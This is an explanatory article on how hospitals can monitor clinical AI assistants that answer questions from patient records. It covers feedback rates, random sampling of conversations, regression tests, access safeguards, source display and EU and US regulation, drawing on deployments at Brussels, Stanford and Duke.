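Asking users to report misses is the easiest way to look for them after launch, but the experience of Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, the Brussels hospital that Griot and colleagues describe, suggests that it will catch very few.

The hospital began with a one-month pilot in which 28 senior physicians from nine specialties had 482 conversations with the assistant. They rated 47 of its 815 responses (5.8%). Of the 22 negative ratings, 16 included a reason, most often omission (six ratings). Only one physician reported a hallucination, but the statement was true and had not yet been entered in the record.

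The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it but submitted only 190 ratings, which covered less than 1% of its responses. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot's volunteers were unusually keen and knew researchers were watching.

Low feedback doesn't mean that there are few errors. In an invented example, 2% of 20,000 answers leave out something important, users notice one omission in ten, and they report one in ten of those they notice. The hospital would receive

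$$20{,}000\times0.02\times0.10\times0.10=4$$

reports about 400 bad answers.

Griot and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of conversations, and Stanford already does something like this with ChatEHR. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback, so Shah and colleagues ran an automatic check on a 10% sample of conversations from the tool's first three months. The 719 summaries in the sample averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. But the check only looks in the record for support for the claims in a summary, so it can't detect facts that the summary left out. To find those, a reviewer has to start from the record and look for what is missing from the summary.

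Automatic checks also need human review. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, had a language model look for errors in the output of Duke's assistant. When people checked a subset by hand, they found that the patient's chart supported most of the claims the model had flagged as errors.

A hospital could instead choose 50 conversations at random each month and have clinicians search those records thoroughly. If 5% of answers had a serious omission, the first month's sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one such answer. If only 1% did, the chance would be 39%.

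Monthly samples could be slow to reveal a sudden fault, so the hospital should also rerun its fixed test questions after any change to the language model, the search index or the record system. Stanford reruns a test set for each of its automated tasks when the underlying model changes. Brussels tests new models on internal tasks and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, before selected physicians try them in practice. The exam questions don't test whether the assistant can still find a patient's notes.

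### Safeguards when a clinician asks a question

**Searching the right patient.** The Brussels assistant gets a temporary access token from Epic that limits it to the selected patient and to data the user is already allowed to see. Duke's security staff tried to extract one patient's data while using Scout on another, and failed. They also found that an early standalone version relied on Epic to decide who could open each record, without checking this itself. The developers fixed this before the wider launch. These safeguards control access to records, so they can't detect a letter filed in the wrong patient's chart.

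**Showing dates and sources.** The Brussels assistant gives its language model the date each allergy, condition and drug was recorded, and shows users the titles and dates of the documents it consulted. Scout links each claim to the original text. Duke's randomised trial tested Scout as a whole, so it didn't measure how much these links helped. Even with dates, one Brussels physician complained that the assistant failed to distinguish a current clot from past treatment with blood thinners.

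**Stating what was searched.** ChatEHR's users choose a time range and types of data before they start, and the Brussels assistant shows which documents it retrieved. At Duke, Scout searches a two-year window unless users enter earlier dates. When they haven't, a line above the answer such as "Notes from before December 2024 not searched" would remind them that older notes were left out. None of these studies tested whether such a notice changes what clinicians do.

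In May 2026, Duke's developers found a rare fault in which part of the search could fail midway and leave Scout with no evidence when it wrote its answer. A check for evidence ran too early to catch this. The developers moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests, which run before every release, to confirm that Scout can't answer without any evidence.

Those tests don't cover searches that find only some of the evidence, which are probably far more common. To test whether a system declines to answer when it should, a hospital would need to include questions that its records can't answer and others where the search finds only part of the evidence. It should count needless refusals as well as unsupported answers, because otherwise a system that refused every question would get a perfect score.

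### Official rules

The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. Links to the source notes help clinicians do this, but they don't show passages that the search missed.

The Brussels assistant is a medical device under European law. Griot and colleagues notified the Belgian medicines agency of it under Article 5(5) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which lets hospitals build devices for their own use, subject to requirements for safety, performance and quality. They classify the assistant as class IIa, a medium-risk category.

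The hospital also prepared for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It documented the assistant's known limitations, tracked changes to the model, and added training and interface features to discourage clinicians from relying on it too much. Its policies also cover monitoring after launch. None of the measures that Griot and colleagues list sets a minimum share of the relevant evidence that a search must find.
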